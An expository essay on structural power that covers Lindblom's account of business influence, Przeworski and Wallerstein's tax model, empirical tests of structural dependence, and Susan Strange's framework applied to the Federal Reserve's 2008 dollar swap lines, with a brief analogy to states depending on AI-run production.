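# Structural power: the state's dependence on capital as a template for its dependence on AI

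## How investors can limit a government without acting

Structural power is influence that comes from an actor's place in the economy. Political scientists distinguish it from instrumental power, which is influence through lobbying, donations, access and personal ties. They developed the idea of structural power mainly to explain how owners of capital affect governments. A government needs private investment for jobs, growth and tax revenue but does not control that investment, so it may avoid policies that would make investing less profitable. This need, and the limit it puts on government policy, is called structural dependence.

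In a hypothetical case, a finance minister plans to raise the tax on company profits by five percentage points to pay for childcare. The ministry's economists expect firms to build less and hire fewer people over the next three years, with the worst effects just before an election, so the minister drops the plan. No firm has complained, because no firm knew about the plan, and newspapers have nothing to report. Still, shareholders keep money they would have lost and parents go without the childcare because of how the minister expected firms to respond.

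Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), a political scientist at Yale, gave the best-known account of how investors can limit a government without acting. He set it out in the book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and sharpened it in the essay "The Market as Prison" (1982).

### Lindblom's argument

Lindblom was an unlikely person to make this argument, because he and his colleague Robert Dahl had helped to found pluralism. This school dominated American political science after the war and explained policy as the outcome of bargaining among many competing groups. Pluralists accepted that some groups had more resources than others. *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley 1983) summarises the early version of the theory, in which these inequalities were not cumulative, most people had some means of influence, and no single asset, including money, gave its holders too much. Dahl and Lindblom retracted part of this view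 in 1976, when they wrote that business had a role in democratic politics "qualitatively different from that of any interest group", and Lindblom explained why in a book the following year.

Lindblom started from the decisions that private managers make in a market economy: what to produce, where to build, which technology to use and how many people to employ. Customers control these decisions only loosely. According to Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom's reasons include that a buyer can refuse a product but cannot initiate one, and that market data do not settle whether a manager should pursue profit or turnover, or over what period. Yet when such decisions go badly, a town can lose its livelihood. Lindblom concluded that business people, though unelected, perform public functions much as officials do.

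In a market system, a government can forbid a firm to do something but cannot order anyone to invest. It has to make investment worth the firm's while, and Lindblom thought economists had badly underrated how much this takes. In his view, sales to customers alone were never enough to get large-scale production going, and governments have always added roads, schools, tariffs, tax breaks, subsidies and research money. Blokland gives the example of Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. The plant was to start with 12,000 jobs, and it required clearing 300 hectares of forest and building new access roads and a railway station two kilometres from the old one. Brandenburg still kept its own rules, and at the start of 2022, half a year after Tesla had meant to begin production, the company had no final building permit.

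Voters blame the government for unemployment and stagnation, whoever caused them, so a minister's career depends partly on decisions made by business executives. An official who understands this will look after business without being asked. Such an official, Lindblom wrote, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured", and need not admire business people either. The official only needs to see that leaders in government and business run public affairs together, and that government must often defer to business for the system to work. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

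Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, point out that Marxist writers, notably Fred Block, arrived at an argument very similar to Lindblom's at about the same time. This agreement between two schools with little else in common counts slightly in the argument's favour. Lindblom's book ends by declaring that the large corporation does not fit into democratic theory, but Anderson (1978), in *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, noted that this is a logically distinct claim. A reader can accept the account of how officials behave and still think the corporation legitimate.

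### Punishment without a threat

In the 1982 essay, Lindblom described the market as a prison for policy because many reforms are automatically punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like this, but no party proposes it, because employers would cut jobs and capital would leave.

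This differs from a threat. When a company tells a minister that it will close a plant unless a tax is dropped, it sets a condition that it can later withdraw. The minister may also suspect a bluff, since closing a profitable plant costs the company money. In Lindblom's case, each firm works out that the new tax would make a planned warehouse unprofitable, and cancels it. Cancelling saves the firm money, so there is no bluff to call. The managers need not dislike the government or even follow politics. Because nobody organised the response, nobody can offer to call it off in return for a concession. Hacker and Pierson describe the pressure as arising "automatically and apolitically" from separate decisions in thousands of enterprises. "Punishment" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since it suggests a punisher. A more neutral term is disinvestment, which means cutting, delaying or moving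 investment, whether or not as a political protest.

The automatic mechanism works whether owners or managers make the firm's decisions, because it requires only that somebody invests when the expected return is high enough and holds back when it is not. Dahl argued that managers had taken control of large corporations from their shareholders, and that the question of control therefore came before the question of ownership. Manley answered that the return on the owners' equity remains the bottom line whoever manages the company.

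Lindblom's argument gives no figure for how much firms would hold back. Doubling the minimum wage is an extreme case. The effect of ordinary taxes depends heavily on their design, and the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein later built a model in which a suitably designed tax on capital income leaves investment unchanged.

### Automatic and strategic use

Firms can also use their place in the economy deliberately. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, complains that the word "structural" has misled people into thinking that structural power must work automatically and that it determines the outcome. In a study of the 2008 bank rescues, Culpepper and Raphael Reinke classified a firm's power by its source and by whether it works automatically or strategically, which gives four combinations. Power works automatically when officials adjust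 without the firm doing anything to make them, and strategically when the firm uses it on purpose.

| | Automatic | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Structural power | A ministry drops a profits tax because its own forecast shows investment falling. | A carmaker tells the government that it will build its next plant abroad unless the tax goes. |
| Instrumental power | A former banker at the treasury takes the banks' view of a new rule as common sense, and no bank has to ask. | More than a hundred organisations join forces to defeat an American bill on picketing at building sites, as happened in the 1970s. |

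Lindblom noticed something close to automatic instrumental power, although the term sounds contradictory. He observed that business people talk with officials about investment and jobs so regularly that when they start campaigning for a political cause, nobody notices the change, including the business people themselves. The oil company Mobil, by contrast, responded to his book deliberately, buying an advertisement in The New York Times to attack it, as The New York Review of Books reported in 1978.

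Hacker and Pierson argue that structural power mostly affects which proposals are considered, while lobbying matters more for how those proposals are worded. Where structural power is strong, firms may hardly need to lobby, so a count of lobbyists and donations can miss most of their influence. It can even make a powerful industry look weak, because an industry that does not lobby may be either powerless or entirely satisfied. In *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, Woll (2019) even argues that lobbying is neither sufficient nor necessary to explain the hold firms can have over politics. Woll's evidence includes the United States, which has the most developed rules on lobbying and campaign finance but which researchers still class as highly open to corporate interests. That fits the structural account, though it could also mean that the rules do not work very well.

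Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, used "structural power" more broadly, to mean the power to shape the frameworks in which others act.

### Anticipated reactions

The minister in the invented case gave way to an anticipated reaction, a response that policymakers expect and adjust to before it happens. Researchers have great trouble observing anticipated reactions because the result is a non-event, either a policy that somebody wanted and no government adopted or a punishment that never came because the government avoided it. Even if a draft of the policy survives in an archive, it may not record why the minister abandoned it. The minister may have feared disinvestment, but voters may also have disliked the tax, or the minister may have lost interest. And since the tax never took effect, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Public conflicts can also mislead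 researchers. Hacker and Pierson show this with policies arranged from left to right, but the same point can be made with tax rates. Suppose reformers want a rate of 35 per cent and business wants 15, and worry about investment has already ruled out anything above 22. If parliament then debates 20 against 22 and chooses 22, anyone scoring the vote will record a win for the reformers. Firms' own statements can mislead too, because a company that expects some tax anyway may endorse the mildest version on offer, and historians may later mistake it for a supporter.

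Woll (2016) uses the term "exercise fallacy" for the habit of looking for power only in observable acts. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat every tax a government failed to raise as proof of business power, even taxes that hardly anybody wanted. To show that business power stopped a policy, a researcher has to establish that officials wanted the policy, expected disinvestment, and would have gone ahead without that expectation.

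### The objection that business often loses

Pluralists replied to Lindblom more directly by pointing to the record. Vogel (1987), in *The new political science of corporate power*, describes their view that business is one interest group among others, and that its power rises and falls with public opinion, the economy and its own political skill. Business lost a good deal in the years before Lindblom's book came out. Vogel (1983), in *The Power of Business in America*, cites a count by which the United States enacted as many federal consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous seventy-five years. Business had initiated only a handful of them. It was also divided, and when large companies voted on their position on labour law reform in the late 1970s, General Electric and DuPont were in the minority.

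Vogel also places the low point of business influence in the recession of 1974–75. This fits poorly with Lindblom's argument, because if officials defer to business out of fear of a downturn, business should be most influential during one. But the recession came soon after the Arab oil embargo and Richard Nixon's resignation, which had both turned the public against people in authority, so I would not give this one episode much weight.

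Lindblom wrote that business people "get a great deal", not that they always win, and that recession or stagnation follows when they do not get enough. He accepted that they quarrel with governments, but thought that neither side questioned private property or the market itself. The New York Review of Books similarly held that business can lose particular negotiations, but that no government can leave it radically displeased if the economy is to function.

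The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared Lindblom's argument to Catch-22, since business harms democracy when it gets its way and the economy when it does not. The complaint is fair, because a theory that is confirmed whether business wins or loses explains nothing. But if Lindblom is right, investment should fall after a defeat that cuts deeply into expected profits and not after one that costs firms little. Testing this requires knowing how each law affected profits, not just counting the laws that business opposed.

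*Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987) adds three criticisms of Lindblom: he exaggerates how much investment decisions matter to the economy, underestimates what politicians can do to influence those decisions, and forgets that workers, not just business people, need inducements to do their jobs. Lindblom did consider unions, and thought their demands would destroy private enterprise long before their power matched that of business, but he asserted this more than he demonstrated it. The criticism about politicians' options seems to me the most damaging, because governments in market economies have done such different things. Critics said that even if the market is a prison, governments have a lot of room to move within it.

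Hacker and Pierson defend a weaker but testable version of Lindblom's argument, in which the constraint varies. It is tighter when firms can move their assets easily. It applies only to policies that officials expect to hurt profits, and it weakens when some firms stand to gain from what hurts others. It also depends on how credible officials find the risk of disinvestment, so a government whose forecasts are wrong can give up a policy that would not have driven investment away.

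### The analogy with AI

A state that needs AI-run production, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most operating decisions, may be limited in the same way as a state that needs investment. If hospitals, tax offices and factories ran on such systems and the government could not quickly replace them, ministers would have reason to avoid any policy that might interrupt the service, even if no one asked them to. The public would need the output, and voters would punish its loss.

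It is doubtful whether the analogy between capital and AI extends to inducement. A company that owns AI systems wants a return and can hold back if it does not get one. If no owner decides whether to invest the profits and stands to gain from the return, it is unclear what the state would have to offer, or to whom. Dependence can also be mutual. Culpepper stresses that large firms need access to markets that states regulate, and an AI supplier may need it too. Governments that have depended on bondholders, banks, a few multinational firms or a single gas supplier provide some evidence of how far the analogy holds.

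## A formal model of dependence on investors

Lindblom described how officials defer to investors, but he did not work out which taxes would make investors hold back, or by how much. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) studied this with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They started from the Marxist claim that no government, whichever party wins the election, can steer the economy against the people who own its productive wealth. Neoclassical economists had come to a similar view. In their model, a suitable tax on owners need not reduce investment once it is in force, but investment can fall while owners are waiting for it.

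### Owners, wage earners and the government

A simplified version with two periods, this year and next, produces both results. Wage earners live on their wages and government transfers. Owners receive firms' profits and choose how much to invest and how much to consume. The government chooses a tax rate and pays the revenue to wage earners. Wage earners can also gain by bargaining for higher pay, but both results concern taxes, so wages can stay fixed.

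The government first sets this year's tax rate. Owners see the rate, predict next year's, and decide how much to invest. Next year the government sets the rate again, and owners withdraw their proceeds and pay tax on them.

The tax falls only on profits that owners do not invest. If a firm earns 100 and its owner spends 60 on new machines, the owner pays tax on the other 40. Call this year's tax rate t0 and next year's t1, and let R be what one unit of investment brings in after a year, so that R = 1.10 means a gain of 10 per cent. An owner who invests 1 gives up only (1 − t0) of consumption, because the government would have taken the rest. A year later the investment has turned into R, of which the owner can consume (1 − t1)R. The return, in consumption gained for each unit of consumption given up, is therefore

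(1 − t1)R / (1 − t0).

If the two rates are equal, the tax cancels out and the return is R, however high the rate. At a constant rate of 40 per cent, an owner who withdraws 100 of profit now has 60 to consume. If the owner invests the 100 instead, it brings in 110 next year, and a tax of 44 leaves 66, which is 10 per cent more than 60. The government is in effect a silent partner that contributes 40 per cent of every investment by forgoing tax and collects 40 per cent of the proceeds.

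An ordinary tax on all profits, by contrast, lowers the owner's return for as long as the tax lasts. At 40 per cent, it leaves the owner 60 to invest and then takes 40 per cent of the gain of 6, so the 60 grows only to 63.6, a return of 6 per cent instead of 10.

### Almost any division of consumption

Suppose owners earn 100, invest 60 and withdraw 40, and keep dividing their profits this way as long as the return stays the same. The government can then choose between very different outcomes without affecting investment.

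| Constant tax on withdrawn profits | Investment | Owners consume | Wage earners receive in transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| 80% | 60 | 8 | 32 |

The static result is that, with the right taxes and transfers, virtually any division of consumption between owners and wage earners is compatible with continued private investment. The exception is a tax rate of 100 per cent, at which owners would have no reason to invest because they would get nothing whether or not they invested.

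Later writers have not always taken this result into account. Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2013), in *Social Democracy and Distributive Conflict in the UK, 1950-2010*, quote a passage from the 1988 paper in which any additional income for wage earners reduces investment "dollar for dollar". They treat it as the thesis to test, although one of their footnotes mentions the tax on owners' consumption. The passage cannot be the 1988 paper's conclusion about every possible tax, but it would fit a government that cannot tax owners' consumption without also taxing their investment.

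The static result also concerns only consumption. Owners who consume 8 instead of 40 still decide where to invest the 60. In a related argument, Przeworski's *Democracy, Redistribution, and Equality* (2012) put the economic cost of redistributing consumption low. In Brazil in 1989, the richest fifth received 65.2 per cent of income and the poorest fifth 2.5 per cent, so an extra tax of 4 per cent on the richest fifth would have doubled the incomes of the poorest. But a transfer that the poor consume does not increase their ability to earn, so the government has to repeat it every year.

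### A tax that owners expect

Now suppose there is no tax this year, but owners expect a 40 per cent tax next year. An owner with 100 of profit can withdraw and consume all of it untaxed. Investing it would bring in 110 next year, or 66 after tax. In the formula, t0 is 0 and t1 is 0.4, so the return is 0.6 × 1.10 = 0.66, and the owner would lose about a third of the money by investing. Owners therefore stop investing until the tax is in force. After that, withdrawing 100 leaves only 60 after tax, while investing it still leaves 66, so the return is back at 1.10.

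An owner who is saving for old age can do so without investing, by withdrawing the 100 now and putting it into gold or anything else the tax does not cover. Even if those savings earn nothing, the owner will have more than 66.

A tax that is much lower than 40 per cent, or far from certain, can also have this effect. An owner who only wants to recover the money will stop investing if next year's expected rate is above about 9 per cent, so a one-in-four chance of a 40 per cent tax is enough if the owner goes by the average outcome. A party that trails in the polls could therefore disrupt investment by proposing such a tax in its manifesto. The model supports Lindblom's 1982 claim that the economy becomes sluggish "simply because we begin to debate or undertake reform".

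The one-year horizon does exaggerate the damage. If the owner can leave the money growing at 10 per cent a year for ten years, a 40 per cent tax when it is withdrawn cuts the return to about 4.5 per cent a year, which some owners would accept. Phasing the tax in over ten years, so that the fraction that owners keep shrinks by the same proportion each year, gives the same return. With the phased tax, investment would be weak for a decade instead of collapsing for a year.

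Przeworski and Wallerstein call this dependence "dynamic" because it lasts only while owners anticipate a policy that the government has not yet carried out. The timing is bad for an elected government, since the slump comes before the tax has raised any money and the recovery may come after the next election. Przeworski, quoted by Fiorio and colleagues, concluded that left-wing governments may serve their own voters best by assuring capitalists that they will not pursue such policies, in which case researchers would have no attempted policy to study.

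Britain's Labour Party may be an example. *Class struggle and distribution in the United States* (Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani, 2025) cites research by Mark Wickham-Jones showing that Labour explicitly based its programmes in the 1990s and 2000s on a belief in structural dependence.

### Commitment and the tax base

The static result holds only if owners believe that the tax rate will stay where it is. *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* explains that taxing away the return on existing capital is efficient, because the factories are already standing, whereas taxing the return on new investment slows growth. A government would therefore like to tax existing factories heavily and promise to spare new ones. But owners know that each new factory soon becomes an existing one, so they have some reason to doubt that the rate will last.

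A government could try to avoid the waiting period by introducing the tax overnight. But owners surprised by a 40 per cent rate may expect 60 per cent next. The return would then be 0.4 × 1.10 / 0.6, or about 0.73, and investment would stop again. Surprise is also difficult in a democracy, where parties campaign on their tax plans and parliaments debate them in public.

In theory, the government could also remove the incentive to withdraw by paying owners a subsidy of 40 per cent on whatever they invested during the waiting year. Investing 1 would then cost them 0.60 and return 0.66. The government would have to fund the subsidy before the new tax raised any revenue, and owners would have to trust it to pay. Still, the example suggests that dynamic dependence is partly a problem of tax design, which supports the critics who thought Lindblom had underestimated what politicians can do.

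The tax's yield is also limited by how much owners withdraw. In the table they withdraw 40, so the government can redistribute at most 40. If they withdrew only 5 and reinvested the rest, a rate of 80 per cent would raise 4, and a firm with no owner drawing money out would pay nothing. Owners who reinvest almost everything could therefore keep a growing fortune, and the decisions that go with it, while paying little tax. They would also have reason to disguise consumption as investment, for instance by having the firm buy a house that the owner lives in. The static result assumes that the tax office can distinguish consumption from investment.

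### Open borders

The 1988 model also assumes that owners cannot move their money abroad. By the 1990s this looked unrealistic. Wallerstein and Przeworski noted that exports and imports of capital had grown twice as fast as trade in goods since 1980, and that Japan, Italy, France, Sweden and several other countries had liberalised their financial markets within a decade. Around the same time, most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, had cut their corporate taxes and their top rates of income tax. Coram (1994), in *Structural Dependence*, mentions the common argument that governments can redistribute less when capital can leave.

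Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that taxing profits reduces private investment only when investors expect taxes to rise. If taxes are stable and of the right kind, a government can collect substantial revenue from uninvested profits without affecting investment, whether capital is mobile or not.

Capital mobility makes escaping an expected tax increase more attractive, but it doesn't give owners a reason to avoid a stable tax. Using the earlier figures, suppose that the owner can earn 10 per cent a year at home or abroad, and that profits are taxed when they leave the firm, wherever they go. If the tax stays at 40 per cent, an owner who moves 100 abroad pays 40 in tax, and the remaining 60 grows to 66 in a year. Leaving the 100 in the firm for that year also yields 66 after tax, so the owner gains nothing by moving it. If the tax is zero now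 and 40 per cent next year, the owner can move 100 abroad untaxed and end up with 110 instead of 66. If capital could not leave the country, the owner could avoid the tax only by spending the money or hoarding it.

Wallerstein and Przeworski concluded that greater capital mobility was not a compelling explanation for fifteen years of tax cuts, which goes a little far. Although they showed that governments could have kept taxing capital with the right instruments, governments that relied on ordinary taxes on investment returns may have had good reason to worry. *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* identifies circumstances in which an open economy's best tax rate on capital income is zero. Mobility also tightened the constraint on governments if investors thought taxes might rise, a possibility that is hard to rule out in any democracy.

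### Taxes and investment in sixteen democracies

Przeworski and Wallerstein preferred a model to historical evidence because records of what governments did cannot show what they could have done. If every government in a sample taxes owners lightly, heavy taxes may be ruinous, or perhaps no government has tried them with the right design. Fiorio and colleagues accept this difficulty but reply that a thesis no evidence could refute would be metaphysics.

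In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank (1992) looked for the constraint in the tax policies of 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984. If governments depend on investors, they should ease the tax burden on business when investment is low. Swank found that they did, especially during economic crises, when low investment also led to cuts in personal income tax. But the response was relatively small and varied with the political context, so Swank concluded that governments have choices. Some governments may have lowered corporate taxes as part of a package that kept investment going while also meeting their core supporters' demands.

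This is evidence that governments react to disinvestment, which is a large part of what Lindblom claimed, but it is less informative about the model. Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2020) point out in *Class, Power, and the Structural Dependence Thesis* that researchers have tested the thesis in both directions. Swank asked whether low investment leads to lower taxes, while others asked whether lower taxes lead to more investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein's results concern how taxes affect investment, particularly taxes that do not exist yet.

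Swank's design also has trouble detecting anticipated reactions. A government might be so afraid of disinvestment that it keeps corporate taxes low for twenty years. If investment then never slumps, the government never needs to cut taxes, and the data show no response, even though this may be the most constrained government in the sample. A small average response could therefore mean that the constraint is weak or that governments had already adjusted to it before 1965.

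### Wages and profits in the postwar United States

Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani studied how income was actually divided, which let them avoid the question of what governments could have done. They distinguished two versions of the thesis. In the weak version, some divisions of income are impossible under capitalism. Hardly anyone disputes this, since firms cannot carry on for long without profits. In the strong version, there is one equilibrium division. Any attempt to push wages above it makes owners invest less, and the resulting unemployment brings wages down again. If the strong version is right, the share of income that goes to wages should stay within a narrow range in the long run, or move only for reasons unrelated to politics or unions.

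The mechanism should also be visible over a few years. When jobs are plentiful, workers win higher wages, profits shrink, and firms invest and hire less. Unemployment then holds wages down until profits recover and firms start hiring again. On a chart with the wage share on the horizontal axis and employment on the vertical axis, this sequence traces a clockwise loop. The economist Richard Goodwin modelled such loops in 1967 with equations that biologists had used for predator and prey populations.

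For the United States, Fiorio and colleagues used annual data on private non-farm business from 1948 to 2022. They separated the pay of production and other non-supervisory workers from that of supervisors and executives, because a rise in executive pay is not a gain for the working class and would be unlikely to set off an investment strike. After removing the long-run trend, they found eleven cycles, nine of them clockwise, and two periods without a cycle. These results tentatively support the short-run mechanism. But the centre of the cycles shifted over time. The trend share of non-supervisory workers was 59.7 per cent in 1948, peaked at 60.2 per cent in 1959 and then fell continuously to about 40 per cent.

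They then asked whether the trend was related to union strength. The unionised share of private employees ranged from 25.5 per cent to 5.5 per cent over the period. Using 72 annual observations, they estimated a model that relates this share to the two wage shares, employment and output, and separates long-run relationships from short-run adjustments. In the long-run equation, a one-point rise in the unionised percentage is associated with a rise of about 1.9 percentage points in non-supervisory workers' share of income, if the other variables stay the same. A simulated rise in membership permanently increases these workers' share and has no apparent effect on output, but it reduces employment after a delay, which gives the thesis some support.

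The study shows that the division of income among Americans changed a great deal, but this is weaker evidence against the strong thesis than it first appears, because almost all of the change was a fall in workers' share. The only rise in the trend was half a percentage point, in the 1950s. The strong thesis limits how much workers can gain, and a fall from 60 per cent to 40 cannot show that they could have reached 70.

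The other difficulty is that supervisors' share of income rose by about as much as non-supervisory workers' share fell. The workers' share fell by about 20 points, while the supervisors' share rose from around 7 per cent at its lowest to 29 per cent at its highest. Fiorio and colleagues describe the combined wage share as constant, so the profit share cannot have changed nearly as much as the workers' share. If profits were a fairly steady part of income for seventy years, a defender of the thesis can say that it predicts this, because owners invest for profit, and that workers and supervisors were only dividing the rest. Fiorio and colleagues answer that supervisors' interests largely coincide with those of owners. That is a reasonable view of class, but managers' salaries are still not profits that owners can invest.

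Their statistical model also leaves out investment, which they replace with total output on the grounds that overall economic activity is what matters. They say the model detects correlations and cannot establish causes. Unions may have declined for the same reasons as wages, although Fiorio and colleagues doubt that changes in technology or law are ever independent of political conflict. Some of the estimates are hard to reconcile. One long-run equation links higher union membership to a higher share for supervisors, but the simulated rise in membership lowers that share.

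Their British study, which covers 1892 to 2018, has less detailed data but is better suited to studying profits because it counts the pay of all employees together. A change in the wage share therefore cannot be just a transfer from workers to managers. Fiorio and colleagues again found some evidence of short-run cycles and much more long-run variation than the strong thesis allows.

None of these studies measures what investors do when they expect redistribution. Daniele Girardi's research on France, summarised by Fiorio and colleagues, comes closer. The left won the French elections of 1981 with an ambitious pro-labour programme, and under the dynamic result, owners should have cut investment at once. Girardi found no negative effect on private business investment, which kept pace with that of other industrial countries from 1981 to 1983. Perhaps investors did not expect the programme to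 last, or expected it to raise demand for what their firms sold. France also still had significant capital controls, so we cannot infer from this episode how owners would have reacted if they had been free to move their money abroad.

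## Strange's structural power and the dollar in 2008

The investors in Lindblom's argument, like those in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, respond to rules made by others. In *States and Markets*, Strange (1988) asked who makes those rules. According to Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, she was reacting to the view, common among scholars since the 1970s, that the United States was losing its dominance of the world economy.

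Strange distinguished relational power from structural power. Relational power is the ability of one party to make another do something it would not otherwise do, as when Germany made neutral Sweden let German troops cross Swedish territory in 1940. Structural power is the power to "decide how things shall be done", which changes the options open to others without pressing them to choose any particular one. In Strange's example, parents promise their son a bicycle if he studies hard. He can still go out and play, but because his parents control the family budget, he would give up the bicycle by doing so.

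### The four structures

Strange argued that structural power comes from four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. She pictured them as the faces of a pyramid, each supporting the others, and held that none is always the most important.

In the security structure, power lies with whoever can protect people from violence or threaten them with it. During both world wars, the British and American navies stopped neutral merchant ships and seized those without a certificate that the cargo was not going to the enemy. A merchant could still sail without the certificate but risked losing the ship.

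Power over production belongs to those who decide what to produce, who produces it and how. Strange gives an example close to Lindblom's argument. In the 1950s and 1960s, the big oil companies knew how to find and sell oil, and they paid royalties to the states that let them drill. A government could expel them, but the royalties were so much larger than its other possible income that most governments were unwilling to lose them. Governments could challenge the companies only after they had learned the business themselves and saved some of the royalties.

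In finance, power comes from control of credit. Strange criticised Marxists for thinking that capitalists have to pile up profits before they can invest. Lenders can create credit, so a firm without profits can invest if lenders trust it. This is also a problem for Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, in which owners invest out of profits. If owners stop investing because they expect a tax, banks could lend to somebody else, although a borrower who expects the same tax may not want the loan.

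People who have knowledge that others want can withhold it or control the channels it spreads through. Strange thought that priests had kept ordinary believers ignorant to preserve this power, and that by the 1980s the most sought-after knowledge was advanced technology. She also counted beliefs as part of the knowledge structure. For example, American influence over the countries that received Marshall Aid rested partly on their faith in American intentions.

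Lindblom and Strange agree that power can work without a threat. But Lindblom took the market as given and studied how it limits governments, while Strange insisted that markets dominate only where those with authority allow it. If capital leaves a country when taxes rise, a follower of Strange would ask who lifted the controls that used to keep it there. In her account, states can hold structural power, as can companies and even the Mafia, and a state can use it to limit what other states do.

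### Who got dollars in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis was a good test of Strange's claim that the United States had kept its structural power. *The Dollar as a Mutual Problem* (Hjertaker and Tranøy, 2022) points out that European banks turned out to be more exposed than those on Wall Street, though European leaders were quick to blame American markets for the crisis. Many European banks had bought American securities with short-term dollar loans that they had to keep renewing. *Federal Reserve Financial Crisis Response* (2016) cites an estimate that Dutch, German, Swiss and British banks had a dollar funding gap of about $1 trillion by mid-2007.

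When private lenders pulled back, the European Central Bank (ECB) could create unlimited euros but no dollars. Only the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could supply unlimited dollars, which it lent to other central banks through swap lines. For example, if a euro is worth $1.30, the ECB gives the Fed €10 billion for $13 billion, and agrees to pay interest and reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks and bears the loss if one defaults. This lending peaked at $583 billion in December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*, which also notes that the Fed has reported no losses.

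The Fed opened its first swap lines in December 2007, for the ECB and the Swiss National Bank, and had approved fourteen by the end of October 2008. Mosler Economics' *2008 swap line advances as a % of GDP* lists the amounts outstanding at the end of 2008, which totaled $553.7 billion.

| Central bank | Outstanding, end of 2008 ($ billion) | As a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | 291.4 | 2.4% |
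| Japan | 122.7 | 2.5% |
| United Kingdom | 33.1 | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 25.2 | 5.1% |
| Sweden | 25.0 | 4.9% |
| Australia | 22.8 | 2.1% |
| Denmark | 15.0 | 4.1% |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 1.1% |
| Norway | 8.2 | 1.7% |
| Brazil, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore | 0 | 0% |

*Drawing the line* (Sahasrabuddhe 2019) lists seven countries whose central banks asked the Federal Reserve for a swap line and did not get one: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. There may have been others.

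The Fed found it hardest to decide whether to offer swap lines to emerging economies. Brookings (2018) reports that officials saw a line for Mexico as a step they could not take back, partly because lending to such countries was the job of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The transcript of the decisive meeting, the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008), shows that staff recommended lines of $30 billion each for Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore, on stricter terms than for richer countries. The four would need further approval before drawing any money, could draw at most $5 billion at a time, and would have to announce their drawings publicly. Staff also worried that other countries would "pile on" with requests, and suggested sending them to the IMF. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, had spoken to the heads of the Treasury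 and the State Department, and told the committee that these were the right four countries "both from an economic perspective and a diplomatic perspective".

Scholars who build on Strange, such as Helleiner (2016) in *Still an Extraordinary Power After All These Years*, see the crisis as support for her view of American power. In 2008 foreign banks were desperate for dollars, even though the United States was at the centre of the crisis and might have expected investors to abandon its currency. Other governments' ability to rescue their own banks came to depend partly on a committee in Washington. Without having to threaten anyone, the committee decided who could borrow and on what terms. A country that it turned down had to spend its own reserves or go to the IMF, which might demand changes in policy.

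Sahasrabuddhe goes further and argues that the Fed favoured emerging economies that shared American preferences. India and Brazil both had economies of around $1 trillion or more, and American banks had more money at stake in India. But Brazil was much more open to foreign capital, scoring 0.65 on an index from 0 to 1 against India's 0.16, and had complained less about American influence over international institutions. The Fed gave Brazil a swap line but not India, although one Fed official called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot". In Sahasrabuddhe's statistical comparison of 129 economies, which accounted for economic importance and inflation, fully open economies had about a 20 per cent chance of a line, and the most closed had about 3 per cent.

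The political explanation fits some countries better than others. Chile was fully open but got no swap line, while Mexico got one without having gained much influence in international bodies. The statistical comparison also counts every economy without a line as passed over by the Fed, whether or not it had asked for one. *Bankers' Trust* attributes part of the pattern to personal ties between central bankers, which would be instrumental power.

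It is also unclear how free the Fed was to refuse. Hardie and Maxfield, whose view Sahasrabuddhe rejects, argue that the swaps show how central the dollar is but don't show that the United States can actively use this position. The Fed feared that trouble abroad would spread to American markets. In September 2008 William Dudley of the New York Fed told colleagues that foreign central banks were seeking larger lines "with some encouragement on our part", according to a Federal Reserve (2008) transcript. Fed staff also preferred to lend to the four emerging economies rather than have them sell their reserves of American government and agency debt during the crisis.

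Those four countries accounted for less than 2 per cent of the money outstanding at the end of 2008. Almost all the rest had gone to rich economies, and the Fed could hardly have refused the largest of them without endangering American banks. The Fed did have discretion, but mostly over countries whose failure would have hurt the United States less.

Even where the Fed had little choice about lending, it influenced the terms. In October 2008, banks in Europe were paying a percentage point more for the Fed's dollars than American banks had paid at its latest auctions. The New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines* reports that the Fed and five other central banks, all from rich economies, made their lines permanent in 2013. South Korea had earlier proposed a permanent system that would not depend on one country's goodwill, but the Fed preferred to leave emerging economies unsure whether it would help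 them again. This is probably the episode's best evidence for Strange, because the Fed was shaping the rules for the next crisis as well as responding to this one.

### The problem of measurement

*Strangely inspired* (Haggart and Germain, 2025) seeks to revive Strange's approach but concedes that she never defined a "structure". It also discusses criticisms by two other scholars. Carla Norrlöf finds Strange's benchmarks imprecise and says she never properly explained how the structures interact. Benjamin Cohen thinks the framework is poorly suited to modern finance, where influence is spread among so many actors that nobody leads.

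A vague theory is also hard to refute. Strange wrote that the American government and the corporations dependent on it may have changed their minds about how to use their structural power, but had not lost it. If so, an outcome that Washington likes is a sign of its power, but one that it dislikes need not count against the theory, because Washington may have chosen not to act. Having four structures makes the theory even harder to refute, because there is no rule for weighing them and a researcher can nearly always find one that fits afterwards. For example, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, France probably had the stronger forces but did nothing. Strange attributed this to a disagreement with Britain over ideas, and she may well have been right, but the theory gave her three other structures to choose from. Wildavsky's Catch-22 objection to Lindblom applies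 here too.

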